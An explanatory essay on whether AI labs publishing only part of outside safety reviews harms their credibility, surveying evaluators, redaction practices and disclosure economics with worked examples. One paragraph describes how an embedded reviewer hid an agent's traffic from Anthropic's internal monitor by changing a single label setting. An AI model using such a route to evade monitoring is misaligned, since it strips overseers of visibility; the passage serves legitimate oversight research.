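# Selective publication of outside criticism and the credibility of AI lab safety disclosures

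## Outside reviews of AI labs and the ways part of them is published

The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, test those models for dangerous abilities, publish documents on how much risk remains, and let outsiders check some of this work. An outside review is any test, red-team exercise, audit or written critique of a lab's model or safety claims by people the lab does not employ. In a red-team exercise, people deliberately attack a system to find its faults. The lab usually has a say in how much of a review the public sees. Publishing criticism can embarrass a lab, but hiding it can look worse, so labs may be tempted to publish only some of it. Whether this reduces trust in a lab more than publishing all or none of it is hard to answer, partly because "some of it" and "trust" can each mean several things.

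### Who reviews the labs, and what they examine

Nonprofit evaluators carry out many of the best-known reviews. The most frequently mentioned is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies what AI systems can do on their own and how that could go wrong. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners and says they have given it access and tokens (the units labs use to measure model usage). Apollo Research looks for models that deceive their developers, and SecureBio tests what models know about dangerous biology.

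Governments have their own institutes. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists the network's ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. Some firms sell testing services. Haize Labs, for example, took part in red-teaming OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Sherwood News quoted the firm's chief executive as saying that nobody could take the labs "at their face value" on safety. Labs also recruit individual experts, who usually sign non-disclosure agreements covering some details of the weaknesses they see.

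OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers compensation to all outside assessors, including nonprofits, that some decline it, and that no payment depends on the result.

Nearly all of this is voluntary for the labs, as Axios notes in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), but legal requirements are starting to appear. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators, and an Illinois statute that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

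Most reviewers test a model by giving it tasks and reading its responses. OpenAI sorts the claims behind such tests into three groups: whether a model has some capability, how well its safeguards work, and how it compares with other models under equal conditions. Sometimes outsiders review the lab's method instead. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, its staff retrained the model to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Outside assessors criticised the procedure. OpenAI disclosed this criticism fairly fully, publishing which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had turned down the others.

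A newer and more intrusive form is the embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the lab with access close to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues date the first to March 2026, when one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. One flaw was that the monitor covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic and hid it from the monitor. Outsiders testing the finished model through its public interface could not have found this flaw.

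Labs and evaluators publish outside findings, when they publish them at all, in a few standard places. A system card is the document a lab publishes with a model to report tests of its abilities and risks. OpenAI includes summaries of outside tests in its system cards. A risk report is a lab's written argument about how much risk its models pose, and some labs issue both a full private version and a redacted public one. Evaluators also publish on their own sites. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read the private version of Anthropic's report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A reader who saw only the first conclusion would get a different impression from one who saw both.

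### Why labs hold material back

Labs cite trade secrets and the danger of misuse as their two main reasons for withholding parts of outside reviews. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both, saying that some information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, also gave the commercial reason when a British House of Commons committee asked about redactions in a METR report, replying that the missing information could speed up other AI developers.

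The misuse reason is that a precise account of how a tester defeated a safeguard also shows others how to defeat it. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* urges evaluators to maximise transparency by default. According to a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, it makes an exception for sensitive material such as test data on chemical or biological hazards and insights into jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, because they can leak into the data on which labs train later models.

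Charnock and colleagues add that labs also worry a review will uncover improprieties and bring reputational or legal trouble. Outside readers cannot tell whether a lab removed a passage for that reason or to protect a trade secret.

### Five points at which selection can happen

A lab can be selective at five stages of an outside review: hiring the reviewer, setting the scope, releasing the finished report, redacting passages, and writing its own summary. Redaction is the most obvious, but the first two stages come before the reviewer has written anything. This section uses an imaginary lab, Larkfield, as the example for each stage.

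Larkfield asks two testing firms for quotes and hires the one that has never published a harsh report, which is selection by hiring. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Labs can also be selective about whether to hire a reviewer at all. Charnock and colleagues warn that labs may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect good news. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes this freedom more favourably, saying that developers may bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to yield a meaningful result. Both descriptions could be true of the same lab, and a reader who knows only that a review took place cannot tell which one applies.

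Larkfield lets a reviewer test the chatbot it sells, but not the stronger model its own engineers use. This is selection by scope, and it means Larkfield could publish the review word for word and still keep the worst problem out of it. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint about OpenAI. She objected that none of the four organisations embedded there could read the company's internal chat and that only two seemed free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. A narrow scope can have an innocent reason, since reviewers have limited time, but it matters a good deal whether the published report tells readers what the review excluded.

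Larkfield commissions four reviews and publishes the two that found nothing wrong. Scientists call this kind of selection the file-drawer problem, because studies with disappointing results are often left in a drawer. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a template for reporting AI tests in which evaluators state how they deal with this problem. Withholding a whole review is hard to detect because it leaves no visible gap in what is published. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, resulted from a pilot that any company could leave without public notice before approving the use of its information. METR disclosed that term, but readers still cannot tell from the four names whether a fifth company started and dropped out.

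Redaction is the removal of passages or evidence from a review before publication, as when Larkfield releases a review but deletes the sentence giving the share of sabotage attempts that its monitor missed. A black bar or a note from the reviewer shows readers that something is missing and roughly where, but without one the text looks complete. In its pilot, METR flagged redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that some supporting detail had been removed without a note.

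A reviewer tells Larkfield that the safeguards failed in three of twenty attempts and that there was too little time to look for more failures. Larkfield's system card reports that "external testers found the safeguards effective in most attempts." The summary is true, but it leaves out the number of failures and the lack of time, and readers can see this only if the reviewer's own report is public. Brundage and colleagues complain more generally that public information rarely lets outsiders determine "whether negative findings were softened or withheld."

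Strictly speaking, selective publication covers the last three of these (release, redaction and summary). It means making public only some outside reviews, or only some findings of a review, where the choice may depend on their content. Hiring and scope affect what there is to publish, so a lab with a good publication rule could still undo much of its value by choosing a lenient reviewer.

The condition about what the findings say matters because partial publication is not always selective. Suppose the reviewer, not the lab, writes a two-page summary of a long report and would have written it the same way had the findings been worse. The public gets only part of the review, but nobody has skewed that part in the lab's favour. However, readers can seldom observe what would have happened had the findings been worse.

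### Nothing, part or everything

The comparison at issue is between three policies: publishing nothing, publishing part, and publishing everything. Each needs some care in its definition.

When no findings from an outside review are published, there are three possibilities. The review may be secret. METR (2026) explains that, to protect confidential information in the most restricted cases, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they use codenames when they discuss it. Alternatively, the lab or the reviewer may have announced a review without releasing any findings. Charnock and colleagues see some value in this but fear a false sense of security if people take the fact of a review as a sign that it went well. Or there may have been no review at all. Outsiders can't distinguish a secret review from no review, but when a review is announced without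 findings, they know that someone has findings and is not sharing them.

Partial publication of an outside review ranges from quoting one flattering sentence in a system card to releasing a long report with a single paragraph missing. These probably affect readers differently, so general conclusions about partial publication warrant some suspicion.

"Everything" means that the lab publishes every outside review it has received, favourable or not, with every finding intact. This is a limiting case that disclosures in practice only approach. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues for sharing as much as possible of the evidence behind a reviewer's conclusions, but acknowledges that the METR investigation she worked on left out its prompts and code. A report that withholds the instructions for a jailbreak but says it worked nine times in ten is much closer to "everything"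 than one that names the jailbreak but omits its success rate.

### Three things a disclosure can change

A publication policy can do well or badly in three respects, and people who argue about transparency often slide from one to another.

Informativeness concerns both the disclosure itself and how someone chose its contents. Credibility is how far a disclosure should move a reader who knows how that choice was made. A clean review is decent evidence if the lab commissioned only one and promised in advance to publish it, but it is worth much less if the lab commissioned ten and picked the best. Informativeness also depends on whether readers get the evidence or only the verdict. Cotra argues that readers who can see the evidence do not have to rely on the evaluator's judgement, and can also tell a hard-hitting evaluator from an overly friendly one. White conceded that Anthropic's redactions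 make METR's work hard for others to verify.

The other two respects concern what readers think. Readers form beliefs about how safe the model is and about the lab's candour, meaning its disposition to publish findings whether or not they are favourable. Trust is how far readers actually rely on a lab's statements. It depends partly on their belief about the lab's candour, and may be much higher or lower than the lab's disclosures deserve.

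These beliefs can move in opposite directions, and some simple arithmetic shows how. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Larkfield's new model is safe, which is odds of 4 to 1. Larkfield publishes an outside review whose author managed to switch off the model's monitor. The reader reckons that a review would turn up such a flaw 10 percent of the time if the model were safe and 40 percent of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the model is safe than if it is unsafe, is therefore 0.10/0.40, or one quarter. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives

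4 × 1/4 = 1,

which is even odds. Belief in the model's safety has dropped from 80 to 50 percent.

Although the review makes the model look worse, its publication makes Larkfield look more candid. The reader began by thinking it equally likely that Larkfield publishes whatever its reviewers find and that it tries to publish only good news. A candid lab would certainly have released this review, while a lab that tries to publish only good news would have done so perhaps one time in ten, under pressure or by mistake. Publication is therefore ten times as likely if Larkfield is candid, so the reader's belief that it is candid rises from 50 to about 91 percent.

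On the same figures, a clean review would instead have raised the reader's belief in safety to about 86 percent and left the belief about candour unchanged, because both kinds of lab publish good news. A survey that asks people only whether they "trust" Larkfield will mix these two beliefs together, since one respondent may answer no because the model sounds dangerous while another answers yes because the lab admitted the problem.

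## Theory of a single report, and when silence is read as bad news

Since the late 1970s, economists have studied a simpler version of the labs' problem, in which someone holds one piece of evidence and must show it or say nothing. Their best-known result, called unraveling, is that under certain conditions saying nothing does not help, because everyone assumes the worst. They developed the theory for product quality and company accounts, so applying it to AI labs takes some interpretation.

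Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary lab from the previous section, has commissioned one outside review, which gives its model a safety score between 0 (very dangerous) and 1 (very safe). Readers who have not seen the review think every score is equally likely, so their best guess is the average, 0.5. Larkfield knows the score and can publish the whole review or stay silent.

### How silence unravels

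If readers at first treat silence as no news and keep their guess at 0.5, every lab with a score above 0.5 will publish, because its true score is higher than that guess. The labs that stay silent then all have scores below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. Once readers notice and lower their guess to 0.25, labs with scores between 0.25 and 0.5 do better by publishing. The average among the silent labs falls to 0.125, and it halves with each further round. After ten rounds, readers' guess for a silent lab is below 0.001.

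Nobody has to go through these rounds in practice. Let s be the score that readers attribute to a silent lab. Labs with scores above s publish, so the silent ones have scores between 0 and s, which average s/2. The readers' guess is correct only if

s = s/2,

and the only solution is s = 0. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, proves the same for any continuous distribution of scores, since the average of the values below some point is always lower than the point itself.

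*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three." The same reasoning applies to vague claims, so buyers should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. If Larkfield announces that its model scored "at least 0.6," readers should take the score to be 0.6.

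Grossman assumed that the seller would never deal with the buyer again, to make the case for hiding as strong as possible. The result therefore does not depend on reputation. Even a lab that did not care about its reputation would publish a mediocre review, because silence would make it look worse.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion using a model of a salesman who can report or conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them. In equilibrium (when neither side would gain by behaving differently), the buyer adopts what he calls "extreme skepticism" and suspects that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. In another equilibrium, the salesman says nothing useful and the buyer ignores him, but Milgrom set this one aside as unreasonable because a buyer who did receive precise information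 would be unlikely to ignore it.

The argument has five premises:

- Nobody can fake the review or its score.
- Publishing the review costs the lab nothing.
- Readers know that the review exists.
- Readers are sceptical, meaning that they work out which labs would choose to stay silent.
- The lab wants readers to think its model as safe as possible.

All five are open to question for AI labs. Cost and the existence of the review need the most attention because economists have built whole models around them.

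If labs could invent scores, all of them would claim a 1 and readers would learn nothing. Grossman contrasts a seller who says that a box holds ten oranges, which the buyer can count, with one who says that a product will "make the buyer happy," which no third party can check. A lab's own assurance that its model is safe resembles the second claim. A review that the reviewer publishes or confirms is closer to the first, though a safety score involves far more judgement than a count. Grossman shows that where quality is too hard to verify, a warranty can also make a seller's claims credible, because a seller who pays for every breakdown cannot profit from misleading buyers. A lab could try to do the same by accepting liability for harm, but it could not pay for a catastrophe.

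A later section covers experiments on how sceptical readers are, but a small calculation shows how much scepticism matters. Suppose that one reader in five takes silence at face value and guesses 0.5, while the rest reason correctly, and that Larkfield cares about the average guess. If labs hide scores below some threshold T, the sceptical readers guess T/2 for a silent lab. The average guess for a silent lab is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × T/2, which equals T when T is one sixth. A minority of trusting readers therefore lets labs hide the worst 17 percent of reviews.

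Labs may also want something other than the highest possible score. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which a firm discloses only moderate results, because very good ones would provoke another party into an action that harms the firm. Real managers also publish a lot of bad news. Smith cites Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma (2020), who found that models of voluntary disclosure could not explain how often managers forecast bad news. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming or may fear lawsuits. An AI lab could have either motive for publishing a bad review.

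### When publishing has a cost

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure to the theory, as Boyan Jovanovic had done a year earlier. Let c be this cost, measured in the same units as the score, so that publishing a review with score x is worth x − c to the lab. Labs publish if their score is above some threshold T. A lab exactly at the threshold gets T − c from publishing and T/2 from silence (the average score of the silent labs), and the two must be equal:

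T − c = T/2, so T = 2c.

With a cost of 0.1, labs hide scores below 0.2. A lab with a score of 0.15 would get only 0.05 by publishing, whereas readers give silent labs 0.1. A lab with a score of 0.5 would get 0.4, so it publishes. Readers judge silent labs correctly on average, since those labs do average 0.1, but they can no longer tell a score of 0.02 from one of 0.18. If the cost is 0.5 or more, no lab publishes, and readers again learn nothing from silence.

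Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, considers the loss of proprietary information the most compelling of these costs. For an AI lab this means trade secrets, which is also the reason Anthropic's White gave British members of parliament. In the model, that reason partly excuses silence. If publishing would give away valuable training methods, a silent lab need not have the worst possible review. Readers should still rate it below average, unless the secrets are so valuable that even a lab with a perfect score would keep quiet.

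However, labs can often redact trade secrets. If Larkfield can delete its training methods from the review and publish the rest, publication reveals almost nothing useful to competitors, and the range of scores that Larkfield can profitably hide shrinks. Trade secrets therefore justify redaction much better than they justify withholding an entire review.

The quality of the review also matters. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, notes that Verrecchia's threshold rises with the cost but, in a 1990 model, falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information harms a firm more. By this logic, Larkfield could more easily withhold the results of a rushed two-day test than those of a thorough study lasting months.

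So far, every lab has faced the same cost. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) let the cost vary and show that complete unraveling can still occur with a positive cost, as long as the cost never exceeds the value of the result. Suppose, for example, that the cost of publishing is always 30 percent of the score. If silence were worth s, labs with scores below s/0.7 would stay silent. Their average score would be s/1.4, or about 0.71s, which is less than s, so the value of silence falls to zero, as it did when publishing was free.

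Some trade secrets probably work this way. If Larkfield scored well because of a safeguard that rivals would like to copy, publishing its review could reveal that safeguard, while a lab with a bad score would have little worth copying. The worst labs therefore can't use trade secrets to excuse their silence. The risk of misuse has the opposite effect, because an account of how a tester got past a model's safeguards is most useful to criminals when the safeguards are weak. The labs with the worst reviews then have the best reason to stay silent, at least about the details.

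Readers usually can't observe the cost of disclosure, and in the model of Bertomeu and colleagues only the discloser knows it. They fitted the model to managers' forecasts of company earnings and estimated costs that were high on average and varied widely between firms. The costs for AI labs are probably not the same size, but it seems likely that they vary too, and that outsiders have to guess at them.

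### When readers do not know whether a review exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information when disclosing it would not reduce their firms' future earnings. In Dye's model, managers do this because shareholders do not know whether they have any information to share. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed this idea further.

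Let p be the chance that Larkfield holds a review, and suppose that publishing is free again but that a lab without a review has no way to prove it. Silence can now come about in two ways. With probability 1 − p there is no review, and readers' best guess about the model is 0.5. With probability pT there is a review with a score below the threshold T, and the average of such scores is T/2. The readers' estimate for a silent lab is the weighted average of 0.5 and T/2, and a lab at the threshold must find that estimate exactly as good as its own score:

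T = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + pT × T/2] / [(1 − p) + pT].

Multiplying out gives

pT² + 2(1 − p)T − (1 − p) = 0,

and the positive solution is

T = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

The threshold is also the score that readers give a silent lab. By the same algebra, the share of silent labs that are hiding something is 1 − √(1 − p).

| Chance that a lab holds a review | Labs hide scores below | Share of silent labs hiding a review |
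|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

When only half of labs have a review, about seven in ten silent labs have none to publish. These labs are average overall, which keeps readers' estimate of silent labs fairly high, so a lab with a score of 0.35 benefits from withholding its review. As reviews become more common, fewer of the silent labs lack one. Readers lower their estimate of silent labs, labs with middling scores then decide to publish, and readers lower the estimate further. This is the same unraveling as before, except that it stops before the estimate reaches zero.

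Even if a reader is 99 percent sure that Larkfield has a review, Larkfield can still hide the worst 9 percent of results. To limit this to the worst 1 percent (a threshold of 0.01), the reader would have to be about 99.99 percent sure.

Labs that commission reviews without announcing them keep readers' estimate of p low. Some terms that evaluators accept for good reasons have the same effect, such as METR's use of codenames for developers and its agreement that companies could leave its risk-report pilot without public notice. A legal duty to hire an auditor every year, like the one in Illinois, pushes p towards 1 for the labs it covers. It would therefore pressure them to publish their audits even if the law did not require publication, provided that publishing was easy and readers were paying attention.

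Readers could also learn directly whether a lab has a review, for instance from a public register of commissioned reviews. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, studied investors who may find out whether a firm has received information, and found that the threshold for withholding falls steadily as this becomes more likely. If Larkfield had announced its review at the start, it could not later pretend that there was none, and it would need a disclosure cost to explain its silence. Smith similarly uses costs to explain silence where managers obviously have the information, and uncertainty about whether the information exists in cases such as drug trials, where outsiders do not know when results arrive.

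A lab can also choose to publish a hidden review later. Suppose Larkfield has hidden a score of 0.3, and users then defeat the model's safeguards in public, so that readers' estimate drops to 0.1. Publishing the old review would now help Larkfield by showing that things are less bad than people fear, but it would also show that Larkfield had been holding it back. Kwon's paper describes managers who reveal their earlier silence in this way, by answering outside bad news with information they had evidently had for some time.

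All these models take the review as given, but labs often choose whether to commission one. If readers can see that Larkfield has commissioned nothing, they have no reason to treat its silence as bad news, and they keep their estimate at 0.5. If Larkfield commissioned a review and published whatever it found, the average estimate would still be 0.5, but Larkfield would have to pay the reviewer, so it may reasonably decide not to commission one. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) finds a similar effect, in which transparency about gathering evidence lets the sender commit to gathering less. However, the paper assumes that the sender can't hide evidence, and it leaves open whether transparency might work better where hiding is realistic, as it is for AI labs. Still, a register of reviews looks safer combined with a duty to commission them than on its own.

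### Blanket rules of silence

A lab might object that its silence has nothing to do with the result because it never publishes outside reviews. If this is true and readers know it, silence is equally likely after a good review and a bad one, and readers should stay at 0.5.

Labs could have a sensible reason for such a rule. Smith points out that a firm facing a disclosure cost would prefer to commit in advance to never disclosing. At the earlier cost of 0.1, Larkfield publishes 80 percent of the time if it decides after seeing each score, for an average cost of 0.08. Readers' estimates average 0.5 under either policy, so Larkfield ends up with 0.42 on average if it decides case by case and 0.5 if it never publishes. Verrecchia's survey separates research on the choices firms make when they already know the information from research on the arrangements they would prefer before knowing it.

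The rule is hard to keep. When a review gives a score of 0.9, Larkfield could break the rule and get 0.8 instead of 0.5. If it makes exceptions for good news, it does not have a rule, and a lab with a score of 0.1 can always claim to have had such a rule all along.

Suppose every lab has a review and can publish it for free, but half of the labs really follow a rule of silence while the other half publish only when it helps them. The calculation is identical to Dye's with p = 0.5, because labs that follow the rule stay silent however good their reviews are, just as labs without a review do. Bertomeu and colleagues represent a firm without information as one for which disclosure is infinitely costly, and a binding rule of silence can be represented the same way. Readers should put a silent lab at 0.41. If only one lab in ten follows such a rule, the figure is 0.24. The objection therefore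 makes silence weaker evidence against a lab, but readers should still mark a silent lab down unless they are confident that it follows such a rule.

Reading silence as bad news is unfair to labs that have a general policy of not publishing reviews, since their scores average 0.5. These labs can protect themselves by announcing the policy before the review begins, ideally in the contract with the reviewer, and by applying it to flattering reviews too. Readers can check a lab's claim against its record. OpenAI, for example, puts summaries of outside tests in its system cards, so a general policy of silence could not explain a missing review. A narrower rule, such as never publishing working jailbreaks, would be more believable and easier to check.

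### One report, published or withheld

These models compare silence with publishing one report. They imply that silence is usually worse for a lab than publishing an average review but better than publishing a terrible one. They also imply that silence hurts a lab more as publishing gets cheaper and readers become more certain that a review exists. The models concern readers' beliefs about the AI system's safety. In the basic versions, every lab has the same self-interested motive, so a lab earns no credit for candour by publishing a poor score.

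Theories of a single report do not cover a lab that holds four reviews and publishes two. Its readers have real evidence, but they may not know how many other reviews there are. Milgrom acknowledged that his argument lets the buyer verify statements like "I have reported everything I know." He suggested treating the number of facts the salesman holds as unknown, but did not pursue the idea. Others have since done so, and a common theme in their work, according to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), is that unraveling fails when the amount of evidence is uncertain and the sender can't prove that there is no more.

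## Theory of many reports, and what a chosen subset tells a reader

When a lab publishes only some of its outside reviews, readers have to judge both what the published reviews show about the AI model and what the others might contain. The theory assumes, as it does for a single report, that the lab can withhold reviews but can't fake them.

### Showing successes and hiding failures

*News Management and the Value of Firms* (Shin 1994) examined firms that do not lie but profit from choosing which news to release. *Disclosures and Asset Returns* (Shin 2003) developed a version with separate projects, and *Disclosure Risk and Price Drift* (Shin 2006) restates it. In this version, a firm runs several independent projects, each with the same chance of success. When reporting, the manager knows how some of them turned out and can show investors any of those results. Investors do not know how many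 results the manager has.

Suppose Larkfield's AI model has ten safeguards. Each works with probability 0.8, and outside reviewers had an even chance of testing each one. They tested five, and four worked and one failed. If readers believed Larkfield reported every result, an honest report would lead them to expect eight working safeguards, the four successes plus 0.8 for each of the five untested ones. But if Larkfield left out the failure, readers would count that safeguard as untested too and expect 8.8. Full disclosure is therefore never an equilibrium in this theoretical model, because a lab whose readers expected it would gain by hiding failures.

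In what Shin calls the "sanitization strategy," the manager discloses every success and no failures, and investors expect this. Let r be the chance that a project succeeds and θ the chance that the manager has learned its result. A project the manager does not mention has either succeeded without the manager knowing, with probability r(1 − θ), or failed, with probability 1 − r. The chance that it succeeded is therefore

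q = r(1 − θ) / (1 − rθ).

For Larkfield this is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. Readers see four successes, count each of the other six safeguards as two thirds of a success, and again estimate eight successes in total. If Larkfield admitted the failure and readers remained just as suspicious of the other five, their estimate would fall to about 7.3. An honest lab gets no reward here, because every lab has the same motives and readers have already allowed for hidden failures.

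The more testing readers think a lab has done, the more they doubt the safeguards it doesn't mention. If reviewers had a 90 percent chance of testing each safeguard, an unmentioned one would have only a 29 percent chance of working. The amount of good news also affects how certain readers are. In the 2003 paper, Shin predicts that a firm's returns vary more after it discloses few successes than after it discloses many, because the outcomes of more of its projects remain unknown.

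The 1994 version deals with vague claims. *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides by Jiang (2025), works through a case with six equally likely levels of quality, in which the manager may learn only a range. Suppose the manager had an even chance of seeing each piece of evidence and reports "at least level 3." A reader who takes this at face value gives levels 3 to 6 a 25 percent chance each, while one who expects the manager to leave out bad news gives level 3 a 53 percent chance. In Grossman's argument about apples, readers should take "at least three" to mean exactly three. Shin's readers are less skeptical because the manager may not know the exact level.

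### What three favourable reviews are worth

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each outside review of Larkfield's model has a 0.8 chance of being favourable if the model is safe and a 0.4 chance if it is not, and that reviewers make mistakes independently. A favourable review then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.4 = 2, and a critical one 0.2/0.6 = 1/3.

If Larkfield commissioned three reviews and all were favourable, the ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Suppose instead that it commissioned ten, has room for only three in its system card, and prints three favourable ones if it can. A reader who knows this learns only that at least three of the ten were favourable. The probability of that is 0.9999 if the model is safe and 0.833 if it is not, so the ratio is only 1.20, even though the reader may see the same three reviews in both cases.

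A complete set of two favourable reviews and one critical one has a ratio of 2 × 2 × 1/3 = 1.33. This full record is therefore slightly better evidence of safety than the selected praise.

To calculate the ratio for silence, suppose that half of labs commission no reviews, while the rest commission ten and publish three if at least three are favourable. Labs with safe models are then silent 50.0 percent of the time and labs with unsafe models 58.4 percent, a ratio of 0.86. The last column of the table assumes that the reader starts with the 80 percent belief in safety used earlier.

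| What the reader sees and knows | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Three favourable reviews, no others exist | 8 | 97% |
| Two favourable and one critical, no others exist | 1.33 | 84% |
| Three favourable reviews chosen from ten | 1.20 | 83% |
| Silence, when half of labs have no reviews | 0.86 | 77% |
| All ten reviews, of which three are favourable | 0.004 | 1% |

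A lab with three favourable reviews out of ten does far better by publishing only those three than by publishing all ten, and somewhat better than by publishing none. So even a reader who knows the lab chose which reviews to publish still gives it a little credit for safety.

The advantage of the mixed record depends on how many reviews the lab had to choose from. Three favourable reviews have a ratio of 4.6 if they come from a pool of four, 3.0 from five, 1.46 from eight and 1.30 from nine, so the mixed record is better only if the pool contained at least nine. Nine full outside reviews of one model would be a lot, but a lab that selects individual findings or test runs could have hundreds to choose from.

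The limit of three also matters. If Larkfield could publish as many reviews as it liked, and readers knew that it had ten, they would take three favourable reviews to mean that the other seven were critical. The ratio would be 0.004, the same as if Larkfield had published everything. This is unraveling again, and Larkfield can avoid it only if readers believe that space is limited or do not know how many reviews there were.

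Someone other than the lab could choose which reviews to print. Fishman and Hagerty's *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure* (1990) shows that when a party can verifiably disclose only some of its information, rules limiting its choice can make disclosure more informative. Suppose Larkfield has ten reviews and may publish one. Even an unsafe model has a 99.4 percent chance of getting at least one favourable review, so if Larkfield chooses after seeing the results, a favourable review has a ratio of about 1.01. If Larkfield had to name the review before seeing any results, a favourable one would have a ratio of 2.

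However, Fishman and Hagerty claim this only for certain circumstances. If Larkfield publishes the better of just two reviews, a favourable one has a ratio of 1.5 instead of 2. If the published review is critical, readers know that both were, and the ratio falls from 1/3 to 1/9. Selection therefore makes a favourable review weaker evidence and a critical one stronger evidence, so whether readers are better off depends on which kind would change their decisions.

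### When selected results are more informative than random ones

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, asked whether people learn more from the highest results in a large pool or from the same number picked at random. The answer depends on how the errors are distributed. When they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), selection always helps a reader who expects it.

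Suppose each review gives Larkfield's model a safety score equal to its true safety plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The best of ten scores will be about 1.54 too high on average. A reader who knows that Larkfield picked the best of ten can subtract 1.54, and the remaining error has a standard deviation of only 0.59. The corrected top score is therefore a more accurate measure of the model's safety than a single score chosen at random.

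When errors follow an exponential distribution, which occasionally produces very large overestimates, selection always makes a single result less informative. The best of ten results is often a fluke, and the standard deviation of its error is about 1.24, compared with 1 for an unselected result. The 2018 working version of *Strategic Sample Selection* identifies a distribution between these two, the Gumbel, for which selection doesn't change how informative a result is. The sender then pays for extra tests that the reader discounts completely, and would do better to promise not to run them.

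This finding is a weak defence of selective labs because it compares one selected score with one random score. Publishing all ten and letting readers average them would cut the error to 0.32. The finding also requires the reader to know how many scores there were. Di Tillio and colleagues find that uncertainty about this number tends to hurt the reader, although selected results can still be better than random ones.

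Selection can also harm both sides. In a simpler model from *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017), a researcher tests a treatment at two sites and reports only the better result. An evaluator approves the treatment if its expected benefit exceeds its cost. When all the underlying chances are even, an honest test at one site gives the top result 25 percent of the time, and the evaluator then expects a benefit of 0.75. With selective reporting, the top result appears 44 percent of the time, but the evaluator then expects a benefit of only 0.71. If the treatment's cost is 0.73, the evaluator will sometimes approve it after an honest report but never after a selected one.

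Di Tillio and colleagues call this a "credibility crisis" because both parties would gain from a procedure that prevented the researcher from selecting. In this example, it occurs if the required benefit is between 0.71 and 0.75, or in a narrow band between 0.375 and 0.40. A lab facing a very demanding regulator could be in this position, but if the regulator required only 0.6, the lab would gain from selection. In an experimental test of the theory, also titled *Persuasion Bias in Science*, researchers always gained from being able to manipulate, and evaluators departed significantly from the predictions.

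### Why a biased sender includes some criticism

The discussion so far has assumed that a selective lab publishes only praise, but real companies often admit some faults. In *Strategic argumentation*, Dziuda (2011) explains why a sender who cares only about persuasion might do this. In the model, an expert has arguments for and against an option and can show any of them, but can't prove that there are no others. Some experts are honest and show everything, while others, the persuaders, want people to choose the option whatever its merits. In every equilibrium, persuaders include some arguments against their own side.

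Honest experts rarely have arguments on only one side. If every persuader showed only favourable arguments, people would distrust one-sided reports but believe a report with a single unfavourable argument, since it could only come from an honest expert. Persuaders would then start to include one too. Dziuda's 2006 working paper mentions an advertisement for the database program dBase IV, which admitted that the product cost more than its competitors and handled errors less well.

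Suppose Larkfield's reviewers have made 50 favourable findings and somewhere between 0 and 50 critical ones, with every number equally likely, and suppose half of labs are honest. Solving Dziuda's equilibrium condition for this case gives a cutoff of about 18 critical findings. Persuaders always show all 50 favourable findings and never more than 18 critical ones. Readers who see such a report estimate that 74 percent of all the findings are favourable, whether it contains two criticisms or fifteen. A report with fewer criticisms looks better if the lab is honest, but means that more criticisms are missing if the lab is not, and the two effects cancel out.

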